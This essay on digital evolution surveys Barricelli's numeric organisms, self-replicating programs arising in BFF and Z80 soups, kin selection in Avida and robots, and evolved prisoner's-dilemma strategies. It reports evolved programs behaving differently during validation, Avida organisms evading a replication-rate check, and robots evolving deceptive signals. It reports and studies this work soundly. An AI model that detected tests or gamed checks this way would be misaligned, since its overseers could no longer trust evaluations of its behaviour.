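A lone 1 just drifts to the right, one square per generation. Now put a 1 on square 3 and a −1 on square 4. The 1 moves to square 4, directly below the −1, so a second 1 goes one square to the left of where the first began, on square 2. The −1 moves to square 3, below the 1, so a second −1 goes to square 5. The pair has become two pairs, and the next generation has three:

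| Generation | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| 2 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Nothing new can appear under these rules, so Barricelli changed what happens in a collision to obtain mutations. For example, a 3 on square 1 and a −4 on square 8, with only empty squares between them, both move to square 4. Under one of his mutation rules, that square receives a new number, −7. Its size is the distance between the nearest numbers on either side in the row above, and it is negative because those two numbers have opposite signs.

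Larger groups form just as readily. In one of Barricelli's examples, a row containing only the numbers 5, 1 and −3 settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern eight squares long: 5, −3, 1, −3, an empty square, −3, 1 and another empty square. Applying the rules to a row filled with this pattern reproduces it three squares further left. Barricelli called such groups "symbioorganisms". Some repaired themselves after he deleted many of their numbers, and some exchanged numbers when they met, much as organisms exchange genes.

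Parasites also appeared. Barricelli filled a row of 80 squares by tossing two coins for each square, writing 1 for two heads and −1 for two tails, and leaving the square empty if the results were mixed. Several symbioorganisms formed within 100 generations, including the pair (1, −1) and a pattern six squares wide. The wider pattern lost its numbers one by one and vanished when it was alone. When Barricelli placed it next to the pair, it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed the pair.

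Barricelli wrote rule 2 to force numbers to cooperate, but it only forces them to depend on other numbers. A number multiplies by landing under a different number, which need not benefit. Tierra's hosts were open to parasites for a similar reason, since any program could run their copying code and give nothing in return. The two systems share no code, so Ray's ancestor cannot be the whole explanation for Tierra's parasites. In 1989, a reader of Barricelli would have had good reason to predict that parasites of some kind would appear in Tierra.

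In 1962 Barricelli wrote that he had developed the number organisms to test a prediction that a large class of symbiotic structures would share many features supposedly unique to life, including self-reproduction, crossing, parasitism, self-repair and evolution. He drew up this version of the list after the runs of 1953 to 1956, so it is weak evidence that he foresaw each item. The idea that cooperation would produce organisms is older than the runs, and he had built it into the rules. He had also already theorized that genes were former virus-like organisms that could change hosts, so he was at least prepared for parasites.

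Barricelli was less prepared for how his runs ended. In the larger experiments, which used rows of 512 squares, a single primitive organism usually filled the whole row within a few hundred generations. Different numbers then stopped colliding, so mutations stopped too. In other runs the row became permanently disordered, apparently because a parasite had used up its hosts and starved. Barricelli called the uniformity a technical difficulty that "showed up at once", and admitted that he did not fully understand the disorder. He got around both problems by applying different mutation rules in different parts of the row and by exchanging segments between parallel runs.

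With these changes, one experiment continued for 5,000 generations. Around generation 1,100 the row was almost entirely disordered, but organisms made of multiples of three survived there or returned from a parallel run. By generation 1,600 all their numbers were multiples of six. When Barricelli placed the organism from generation 5,000 beside its predecessor from generation 1,800, the later one took over the entire row within 27 generations. He reported that the same changes would probably fail with other combinations of rules. He could therefore foresee the kind of structure that would form, but not how long a run would remain interesting.

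Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, replicated Barricelli's one-dimensional experiments and extended them to two dimensions. They draw the same lesson from his results, that a world with one collision rule produces organisms but not open-ended evolution, while a world with different rules in different regions keeps changing for longer. Tierra, which had one set of rules throughout its memory, also produced novelties and then stalled.

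### Coreworld and unprotected memory

Barricelli's organisms were patterns of numbers, not programs. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen and three colleagues described Coreworld, a soup of computer instructions based on Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a shared memory. According to *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), many programs ran at once in Coreworld on a single stretch of memory that held both instructions and data, and any program could overwrite any other. Each operation used up some of a local supply of "energy".

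Large structures formed in Coreworld, along with loops from which execution never escaped. The replicators that often took over had only two instructions, one that copies a memory cell (MOV) and one that starts another instruction pointer (SPL). Rasmussen's team also planted a more complex working replicator, but it did not take over, and errors in its own copying eventually drove it extinct. This surprise was the opposite of Tierra's, because a program that could copy itself failed in a world that supported much simpler copiers.

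Ray's write-protected memory and mutation-tolerant language made it easier for larger programs to survive in Tierra. Because write protection stopped programs from overwriting a neighbour's code, they could exploit the neighbour only by running that code.

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself, so it could not show how self-copying begins. Andrew Pargellis addressed that question in 1996 with a system whose replicators arose from random starting programs or from mutations of imperfect copiers. *Computational Life* studied the same question on a much larger scale, in a memory as unprotected as Rasmussen's.

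### Replicators from random bytes

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, used several programming languages but relied mainly on BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. A BFF program is a string of bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. Six instructions either move one of two markers, called heads, along the string or change the byte under the first head by one. Two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two form a loop that ends when the first head reaches a zero. The program has no input or output, so it can only rewrite the memory that contains it.

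A run begins with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, and then repeats one cycle:

1. The system pairs strings at random and joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It executes the joined string from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup.
4. It changes some bytes at random, at a default rate of 0.024%.

The system doesn't use a score to select strings, and it never creates or removes them, so a program can multiply only by overwriting its partner. One evolved replicator does this with a short loop. Each pass moves the writing head one place to the left, copies the byte under the reading head to that position, and then moves the reading head one place to the right. The first pass takes the writing head from the start of the joined string round to the end, so the first byte is copied to the last position, the second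 byte to the second to last, and so on, until a reversed copy of the program fills the partner's half. The reversed copy also works because the program reads the same in both directions.

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured what they call high-order entropy. This is the Shannon entropy of the soup's bytes, which depends only on how often each value occurs, minus the length per byte of the shortest description of the whole soup. They estimated that length with a compression program. Random bytes do not compress, so the two terms nearly cancel. A soup full of copies compresses well, so the measure rises sharply.

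In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing, and in a few they did so almost at once. To find out where the replicators came from, the team varied the conditions. When runs were stopped after 128 epochs, which is long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, replicators had taken over in only 3 runs in 1,000. When the team planted one handwritten replicator, replicators took over in 22% of runs in the same time. If random replicators spread as well as the handwritten one, no more than about 14 runs in 1,000 can have started with one.

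Mutation was not essential either, since takeovers were roughly as frequent without it. When the team removed mutation and also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, about 50% of runs produced a takeover. They reported being surprised by this increase and did not explain it. The fixed pairing is the likelier cause, since removing mutation alone had made little difference. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

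The soup kept changing after a takeover began. In one run traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355 but could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup. A different family of replicators eventually took over. On a grid where programs interacted only with near neighbours, replicators spread in a visible wave, and several variants coexisted and competed.

Replicators also arose in other languages. A version of Forth, a language that keeps its working values in a stack, allows a replicator one byte long, and nearly all its runs made the transition to replicators within 1,000 epochs. In another version, the team used a single memory of 65,536 bytes with no boundaries between programs, similar to Coreworld. Replicators that spread only locally appeared within seconds, and more robust ones after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. The robust ones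 tended to carry a long stretch of useless code in front. The team thinks this padding probably helped because execution could start anywhere in memory, and starting partway through working code usually causes an error. Replicators can therefore arise and last even in unprotected memory.

The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one value from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes, though a variant they designed allowed one of 25 bytes. Replicators planted by hand often took over the soup in both versions, but none arose from random strings in billions of executions. Knowing that a language permitted replicators was therefore not enough to predict whether they would appear.

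The researchers knew of the earlier systems and were looking for replicators, so the kind of outcome they got in BFF was not a surprise. But they had no general theory of which languages would produce replicators, and they learned the mechanisms by tracing the programs afterwards. The 40% figure helps forecast how many runs in a large batch will make the transition, but not which ones or when.

### A simpler explanation

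Two years later, Agüera y Arcas and another member of the original team joined a study that challenged the team's main interpretation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, asked whether programs that rewrite one another are a good way of finding replicators. The 2024 measurements could not be used to test this because they detected a replicator only after it had spread, so the new study used a test that can detect a single one. The test runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside fresh random bytes, and continues for five rounds on several parallel strings. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

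In the ordinary soup, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction changes up to two programs, so this amounts to 5 million programs tested. Knierim and colleagues compared the soup with two searches in which programs never interact. One draws a new string each time, and the other keeps its strings and repeatedly changes about one byte in a hundred, close to the soup's own rate of change. They also varied how often the search chose each byte value.

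| How the search chooses bytes | Programs tested, new string each time | Programs tested, 1 byte in 100 changed |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies that the soup itself writes before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

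The value 64 helps because this variant of BFF reads the heads' starting positions from the string, and a gap of 64 places the heads at matching points in the two programs. Drawing new strings with that adjustment takes about 1/53 as many programs to find a replicator as the soup does.

These figures make the 2024 result much less surprising. About one random string in 29 million is a replicator, only slightly rarer than a string that begins with three particular bytes. A soup that goes through millions of strings will produce one by chance. The same reasoning suggests why SUBLEQ failed. If a replicator needs 25 particular bytes, the chance of drawing it at random is about one in 10⁶⁰. Real replicators allow some variation, which improves the odds, but the improvement would have to be enormous to matter.

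The comparison is less one-sided than the fifty-threefold advantage suggests, because the fastest searches rely on people who know which ten values are instructions and why 64 is useful. Without that knowledge, drawing new strings takes about six times as long as the soup, and changing one byte in a hundred takes nearly ninety times as long. Interaction among programs does shift the soup towards useful bytes. Knierim and colleagues correctly reply that a person can easily choose better byte frequencies than the soup does. That is a reason not to use the soup as a search method, but it does not show that the soup gains nothing from interaction.

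They also tested whether replicators arise when smaller pieces of code join together, as Barricelli's theory would suggest. They tracked "mergers", in which a program copies two or more neighbouring bytes that no program had copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that built mergers on top of mergers beyond a set depth. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limit that allowed copying. However, they no longer took over the soup. Even with all copying forbidden, programs occasionally turned into replicators by adding and subtracting. Ashford and colleagues see a close parallel between BFF's replicators and Barricelli's symbioorganisms, since both emerge from local interactions that nobody designed to produce them. The blocking experiments limit the parallel, because they show that a BFF replicator can arise without combining anything, whereas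 Barricelli's numbers cannot multiply without partners.

Replicators need interaction to spread, so a search that treats every string in isolation can find a replicator but never fill a soup with it. The new study does not change the account of what happened later in the soups, including the waves on the grid and the replacement of one family by another. It also does not explain why fixing the pairings made takeovers more frequent.

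### Programs that copied in one setting and not in another

The programs in the 2024 experiments had no task besides copying. Barricelli had already added one in the early 1960s. According to Ashford and colleagues, when symbioorganisms competed for the same place, he had them play a simple game called TacTix, with their numbers encoding the moves, and let the winner reproduce. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined a task with self-copying that had to arise on its own.

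Their soup contained 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80, a real processor. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to compute, such as *n*² + *n*. Each program went through "validation" before it could interact with a neighbour. The system placed an input between 0 and 15 in a processor register named D, ran the program alone with blank memory beside it, and read the answer from another register. A program that was right on three inputs proceeded to the interaction with a probability of up to 1, and any other program with a probability of 0.3. In the interaction, the system joined the program to its partner and ran the pair, as in BFF. Correct answers therefore gave a program more chances to copy itself, but its own code had to do the copying.

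The earliest replicators consisted of one pair of instructions repeated along the whole string, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, and needed only about four bytes. Code that solved tasks could then fit in the remaining space, and it became more common. LDIR replicators also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. They still had an advantage because they survived mutation better than the early type.

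Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and its close relatives, leaving only LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time. Programs that ran LDD in a loop evolved and again replaced the early replicators, though much more slowly. This is unusually direct evidence for distinguishing the kind of strategy that evolves from its mechanism. After the first result, an observer could reasonably have forecast that some compact copier would take over again, but the mechanism depended on which instructions were available. Even the forecast of a takeover was conditional, because without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

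The team also penalized programs for the time they spent in validation. Each extra step slightly lowered the chance of an interaction, and in the standard setting a program that used all 512 steps had its chance reduced by 0.3. Programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some also behaved differently in validation than in interactions. During validation, register D holds the input, which is non-zero in fifteen cases out of sixteen, but the system always sets D to zero for an interaction. These programs halted early if D was non-zero and carried on if it was zero.

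Other programs used the same cue to skip copying during validation, when the copy would go into a temporary space that the system discards. In one program that computes *n*², the two bytes of the LDIR instruction lie inside a longer instruction. When D is non-zero, the processor reads them as part of a memory address and copies nothing. When D is zero, the program jumps to the second byte of the longer instruction, where the processor reads the same two bytes as LDIR and copies the program. This program needed about 26 steps on average in validation, whereas a program that had the easier task of doubling a number but copied itself every time needed 55.

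The saving explains why such behaviour was worth evolving, and perhaps also why it was rare. Skipping a copy of 46 steps raises the chance of an interaction by less than 3 percentage points in the standard setting. Halting at all can save ten times as much. Across 800 runs with eight levels of penalty, conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is a perfect association). The programs skipped an operation that used steps but had no lasting effect in validation. They were not evading a test, because nothing in the set-up tested whether a program would copy itself. The Avida organisms, by contrast, acted differently under test and so escaped a check on their replication rate.

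Cicala and colleagues introduced the penalty to see whether it would make programs more efficient, so they anticipated that kind of response. They do not report predicting that programs would use register D to tell the settings apart. Yet this mechanism was easier to foresee than the parasite in Tierra, because programs could read only two differences between the settings, the value in D and the contents of the neighbouring memory, which was blank in validation. Someone who had listed those differences beforehand would have included the right cue, but probably would not have predicted the instruction with two readings.

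These runs were harder to predict because the programs had to evolve their own copying. A small share of interactions paired programs from different niches, so solutions to easy tasks could spread and become starting points for harder ones. The team traced which solved niche had most recently contributed material to each new solution, and repeated the experiment with copying built into the system. With built-in copying, solutions to a given task usually drew on the same niche from run to run, and the programs solved more of the hard tasks. When copying had to evolve, the contributing niche varied much more between runs, and raising the mutation rate in the built-in version did not reproduce that variation.

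## How cooperation evolves and is exploited

Barricelli's numbers and the group-living programs in Tierra cooperated because they could not reproduce alone. Altruism is harder to explain, because an altruist could reproduce without its neighbours but still helps them, even though this reduces its own reproduction. Altruists have evolved in several digital systems, usually along with cheaters, which benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Biologists had a mathematical theory of altruism decades before anyone evolved altruism in software, so the theory's predictions are easier to check than Ray's, which survive mostly as recollections.

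### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked when selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help others at its own expense. His answer was that the gene spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses and *b* is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains three. Between siblings, *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds 1, so the gene spreads. Between cousins, it is 0.375, so the gene dies out. With cousins, the gene would spread only if the recipient gained more than eight offspring.

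The same numbers show how a cheater can benefit. Four siblings sit in a ring, and each helps the next. Each loses one offspring by helping and gains three from being helped, a net gain of two. If one of them stops helping, it nets three, while the sibling it should have helped loses one. The cheater now does better than its siblings, but the family's total gain falls from eight to six, below that of families without a cheater. If cheaters keep spreading within families, a helper's siblings carry the helping gene less and less often. Once *r* at that gene falls below 1/3, selection no longer favors helping. Anyone who knew the rule could have forecast both cooperation among relatives and attempts to exploit it, but not how a cheater would work or how helpers might avoid it.

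*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that foraged in groups of eight. Each robot had 33 genes, set at random in the first generation, and could share the food it found with its group. The experimenters ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations of five cost-to-benefit ratios and five degrees of relatedness. The rule correctly predicted the minimum relatedness at which sharing evolved. Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own* adds that no gene had to be devoted to altruism. A theorist could therefore have predicted which populations would share without knowing how the robots' controllers would produce the behaviour.

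Such success depends on which version of Hamilton's rule one uses. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a general version, an approximate one that assumes weak selection, and a special one that needs further restrictive assumptions. The general version is always true because its costs and benefits are calculated from how the population actually fared, so it cannot forecast anything. The robot experiment was a real test because the experimenters fixed the costs, benefits and relatedness beforehand.

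Biologists still argue about the wider theory, called inclusive fitness, which counts a gene's effects on relatives as part of its success. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) respond to recent proposals to replace it. They argue that the theory's supposed failures rest on misunderstandings, and that the proposed replacement predicts correctly only where two errors cancel out.

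### Suicide for the benefit of relatives

Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* burst and release a toxin that kills unrelated bacteria nearby. Their relatives are usually resistant and gain from the reduced competition. *Kin-Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters* (Goings, Clune and colleagues, 2004) added an instruction with this effect to Avida. An organism that executed it had a 5% chance of exploding, so most carriers lived long enough to pass the instruction on.

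*More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) reports that suicidal altruism evolved even though the organisms could not communicate. It was more likely to evolve when offspring stayed close to their parents than when the system scattered them at random. Hamilton's rule predicts this difference, because neighbours are more closely related in a population that does not mix.

Self-destruction could also spread for other reasons, such as being a side effect of a useful trait. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, tried to rule these out. They removed Avida's rewards for computation, so an organism could speed up only through a relative's death, and ran 30 populations per treatment for about 2,000 generations. In one treatment, a successful suicide made nearby relatives run five times faster, and 12.52% of organisms ended up executing the suicide instruction.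 In another, it slowed nearby non-relatives to a fifth of their speed, and 7.11% did. When suicide had no effect on other organisms, 0.09% did. The controls are strong evidence that benefits to relatives were enough to produce the behaviour.

The experimenters also had to decide which organisms counted as relatives. By default, the instruction treated two organisms as kin if their 100-instruction genomes differed in at most three places. Vostinar and colleagues varied this limit from 0 to 100 because they expected problems at both extremes. A generous limit lets cheaters that lack the suicide instruction benefit from it, while a strict one excludes organisms that have the instruction but have picked up a few unrelated mutations. Helping relatives directly worked over a narrower range of limits than harming their competitors.

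Johnson and colleagues gave the organisms a way to control when they exploded. A new instruction checked what share of the surrounding cells held relatives, and a second one allowed an explosion only if that share was below a threshold. The researchers hoped that organisms would use these instructions to avoid exploding among relatives, where there were no competitors to kill. By the end of the runs, a typical organism executed the explosion instruction about twice and the sensing instruction about once, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that does nothing. Organisms that could sense their relatives killed more competitors per explosion than those that could not, and won contests against them.

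Evolution had much less room to surprise anyone here than in Tierra. The experimenters provided the suicidal act as a single instruction and tested whether and when organisms would use it. In Tierra, cheating had to evolve from combinations of instructions intended for copying.

### Helping the right neighbour

People can misread a theory's prediction even when it is clear. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) documents a case in Avida. Inclusive fitness theory predicts that selection will favour the altruists that most accurately direct help to other carriers of the same gene. The most accurate conceivable method is a "green beard", a gene that gives its carrier a visible marker and makes it help anyone with that marker. Hamilton proposed the idea as a thought experiment, and biologists later found examples in nature.

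Each experiment consisted of 50 runs and began with 3,600 identical organisms that could only copy themselves. Mutations could add instructions for donating energy, which organisms used to get processor time. With each donation, the giver lost 5 units of energy and the receiver gained 50, and no organism could make more than 100 donations. The instructions differed in whom they helped: a parent or offspring, a neighbour whose genome was at least about 85% similar, a fellow green beard, or a random neighbour. A dummy instruction served as a control.

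| Ways of choosing a recipient, besides random | The one that selection favoured |
|---|---|
| Kin | Kin |
| Kin, similarity | Similarity |
| Kin, similarity, green beard earned with 1 donation | Similarity |
| Kin, similarity, green beard earned with 100 donations | Green beard |
| Kin, similarity, beard colour that matches the exact number of donations | Matching beard colour |

The first two results were as predicted. In the second experiment, organisms made an average of 90 donations by similarity and fewer than 10 to kin. Donating by similarity was more accurate because about a third of the donations to kin had gone to organisms whose genomes were less than 85% similar to the donor's. Giving to random neighbours did worse than giving nothing, even though neighbours were often related and the recipient gained ten times what the donor lost. Neighbours also competed for the surrounding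 cells, which probably cancelled part of the gain.

Clune and colleagues write that the third result was "contrary to our initial expectations". An organism qualified as a green beard by making a single green-beard donation. If everyone gives twice and receives twice, each organism gains 100 units and gives up 10, for a net gain of 90. A mutant that gives only once still qualifies for help and nets 95. Selection therefore pushed green beards towards making only the one donation they needed to qualify. Because they made so few green-beard donations, donating based on similarity remained the best way to use their other opportunities to donate.

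The researchers tested this explanation by changing the number of donations needed to qualify to 25, 50 and 100. Each time, the organisms' donations rose to the threshold and hardly beyond it. Clune and colleagues then predicted that green beards would win with a threshold of 100, and they did. Organisms that helped only those with exactly the same number of donations as themselves also won. Their recipients' genomes differed from their own by about 53 edits on average, so they were finding partners they could not have identified by kinship or similarity.

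The researchers concluded that the theory was right but that they had misapplied it by treating a gene for giving once as a copy of a gene for giving fifty times. Rescuing a theory after a failed forecast can make it look more reliable than it is, but this correction led to new predictions that could have failed and did not. Still, the researchers knew the theory well and had built the system themselves, yet they overlooked a form of cheating that can be explained with two lines of arithmetic.

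*Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) describes an earlier simulation in which inherited tags evolved along with the strategies that relied on them. Free riders could arise too, by carrying the right tag and giving nothing.

Altruism towards kin needs no threshold. Clune and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment about "kin-cheaters", relatives that give less than they receive:

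1. One member of a family mutates and gives less. Only its closest relatives recognise it as kin, so only they help it.
2. It receives more from them than it returns, and its descendants replace them.
3. The cheaters now receive help only from one another. They do worse than their more distant relatives, who still help each other generously and eventually replace them.

Greater generosity can spread by the reverse route, but only with early luck. A more generous mutant initially loses out to its stingier relatives. If its descendants survive for a few generations, some of those relatives become too distant to count as kin, and the descendants stop helping them.

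### Robots that signalled, deceived and hid

In Avida's altruism experiments, the researchers wrote the helpful act into the instruction set. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, gave their robots only a blue light with no preset meaning. Groups of ten small wheeled robots, mostly simulated, moved around an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both emitted red light, and a robot could distinguish them only at close range. The fitness function rewarded time at the food and penalized time at the poison. The experimenters varied whether group members were close relatives and whether selection acted on individual robots or whole groups.

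Robots evolved to communicate when they were grouped with close relatives or selected as whole groups. In some populations they lit up near the food and were attracted to blue light, while in others they lit up near the poison and avoided blue light. Signalling food was more efficient, but populations that had settled on signalling poison rarely switched, because a robot that switched on its own would mislead its companions. Hamilton's rule gives good reason to expect useful signals among relatives, but not to expect one code over the other.

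When the robots were unrelated and the experimenters selected individuals, deception evolved. Lehman and colleagues report that in some cases, after robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots began to light up at the poison. Groups where this happened did worse than comparable groups without lights.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at competition in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. In this experiment the arena contained only food. The robots soon learned to find it while still flashing at random. As they gathered there, their flashes made the area bluer than the rest of the arena, and other robots used the glow to find the food. Flashing near the food therefore attracted rivals, and the robots quickly evolved to flash less there.

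The robots never stopped flashing completely, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. As robots at the food flashed less, the blue light carried less information, and rivals gained less by following it. A robot that still flashed therefore lost almost nothing, and selection against flashing became too weak to overcome the steady supply of mutations. The populations settled at a low level of information, with much variation between robots.

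According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers had expected competing robots to keep their lights off. Some instead lit up after finding the food and then drove behind it, where it blocked the others' view. This detail comes from a personal communication, so it shows that the behaviour occurred but not how common it was. The researchers were right that competitors would withhold information, but they predicted the wrong mechanism because they considered only the light and overlooked the robot's position.

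### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation can benefit individuals that are related. It can also benefit individuals that meet repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did before. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

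Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *w*. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) points on average. Constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later one, which is no better once *w* reaches 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, and stops being better than constant cooperation at *w* = 2/3. Above this value, no strategy does better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself.

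Tit for tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, although it can never outscore its opponent within a match. It won because it and its opponents often cooperated, which earned both of them high scores. Theory showed that cooperation could last in a long game, but not that it would evolve, because many other outcomes are also stable, including permanent defection.

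Kristian Lindgren (1991), in *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, let strategies evolve in a population of 1,000 players. Everyone played everyone else over an indefinitely long series of rounds, and higher scorers left more offspring. Each genome was a table that listed a move, 1 for cooperate or 0 for defect, for every history the player could remember. A player that remembered only the opponent's last move needed two entries, so tit for tat was 01, meaning "defect after a defection, cooperate after cooperation". One type of mutation flipped an entry, and another duplicated the whole table, turning 01 into 0101. After a duplication, the player remembered one more move but behaved as before until a later mutation flipped one of the entries. Lindgren also made players carry out the wrong move about 1% of the time.

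Such mistakes lower tit for tat's score. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points. Another mistake can push them into mutual defection or bring them back to cooperation. Over a long match they spend about a quarter of the time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25. Game theorists knew of this weakness, so they could have predicted that something more forgiving would replace tit for tat.

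The population began with the four simplest strategies: always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat and its reverse. Players with longer memories later displaced them in a series of takeovers. Long stable periods ended in rapid changes, some of which wiped out many strategies at once. One of the more successful players with a two-move memory cooperated whenever both players had made the same move in the last round. If one of two such players defected by accident, both defected in the next round and then resumed cooperating.

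This strategy punishes defection too lightly. An opponent who defects, earns 5 points, and then goes through one round of mutual defection averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation. Occasional mistakes reduce the average for cooperation to slightly less than 3, so defectors can invade. Lindgren's runs later produced players with a four-move memory that answered a lone defection with two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. Against them, an exploiter averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.33.

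An analyst could have worked out from the payoffs alone that one round of punishment was too little and two were enough, and so could have predicted that forgiving but unexploitable cooperators would eventually do well. The order of the takeovers was harder to predict because each depended on which mutants happened to arise while the current strategies were vulnerable to them.

### Extortion

In 2012, more than sixty years after the game's invention, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of strategies that specialists had largely missed. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* shows that a player X who remembers only the last round can force a fixed relation between the two long-run average scores, *s*<sub>X</sub> and *s*<sub>Y</sub>, whatever Y does. In the case they called extortion, the relation is

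*s*<sub>X</sub> − *P* = χ(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − *P*)

*P* is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1, and χ is a number greater than 1 that X chooses. With χ = 3, X's gain above 1 point is always three times Y's.

Press and Dyson derived this by setting a determinant, a number calculated from a square table, to zero, and so called the strategies "zero-determinant". A shorter argument, which the mathematician Ethan Akin gave soon afterwards, needs only the observation that X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall for ever. Over a long match, the changes in X's chance of cooperating from one round to the next must average zero. X can choose its probabilities so that each change is proportional to the quantity it wants to hold at zero:

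| Last round (X, Y) | X's payoff | Y's payoff | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next | Change from X's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is the fourth column divided by 26. If the last column averages zero over the match, so does the fourth, and that is the extortion relation. This holds whatever strategy Y uses, even one with a longer memory or a cleverer plan.

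Suppose Y always cooperates. In the long run, X defects in 4 of every 11 rounds and cooperates in the other 7. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points and Y averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If Y always defects instead, both end up with 1. Y therefore does best by cooperating fully, which is also best for X.

Press and Dyson found extortion by analysis. Their finding is evidence of how much people can overlook in a game whose rules fit into one paragraph, but it doesn't directly show how inventive evolution is. Part of the result was already known, since Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had shown in 1997 that a player can fix the opponent's score. Researchers had also been evolving strategies defined by the same four probabilities since the early 1990s, but had not drawn attention to extortioners. Work that followed the 2012 paper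 suggests one reason is that extortioners rarely last.

The "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is a single player who keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score. In a population, however, successful strategies become common and then play against copies of themselves. If two extortioners with χ = 3 play each other, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so each scores 1. In a population containing only these extortioners and players who always cooperate, a rare extortioner does well, scoring 3.73 while the cooperators score 3 with one another. Once extortioners are common, the cooperators do better, since a cooperator scores 1.91 against an extortioner, while an extortioner scores only 1 against another extortioner. The two types earn the same when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population.

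Real populations contain better opponents than unconditional cooperators. In *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything*, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze (2013) used mathematics and simulations to find that zero-determinant strategies that coerce their opponents are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. The exception was a population in which such players could recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. They expected this advantage to be short-lived because other players would evolve to defeat the recognition. Green beards in Avida had a similar weakness, since others can imitate any trait used to identify one's own kind.

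Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a different subset of zero-determinant strategies does last. A "generous" player ties the two players' scores to the reward for mutual cooperation, 3, instead of the payoff for mutual defection. If χ is 2 and the opponent ends up half a point below 3, the generous player ends up a full point below. It never outscores its opponent, but two generous players get 3 each. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies resisted replacement and could replace uncooperative zero-determinant strategies. The smallest populations differ because a player there can gain as much by lowering a rival's score as by raising its own. When there are only two players, whoever wins the match has the higher fitness.

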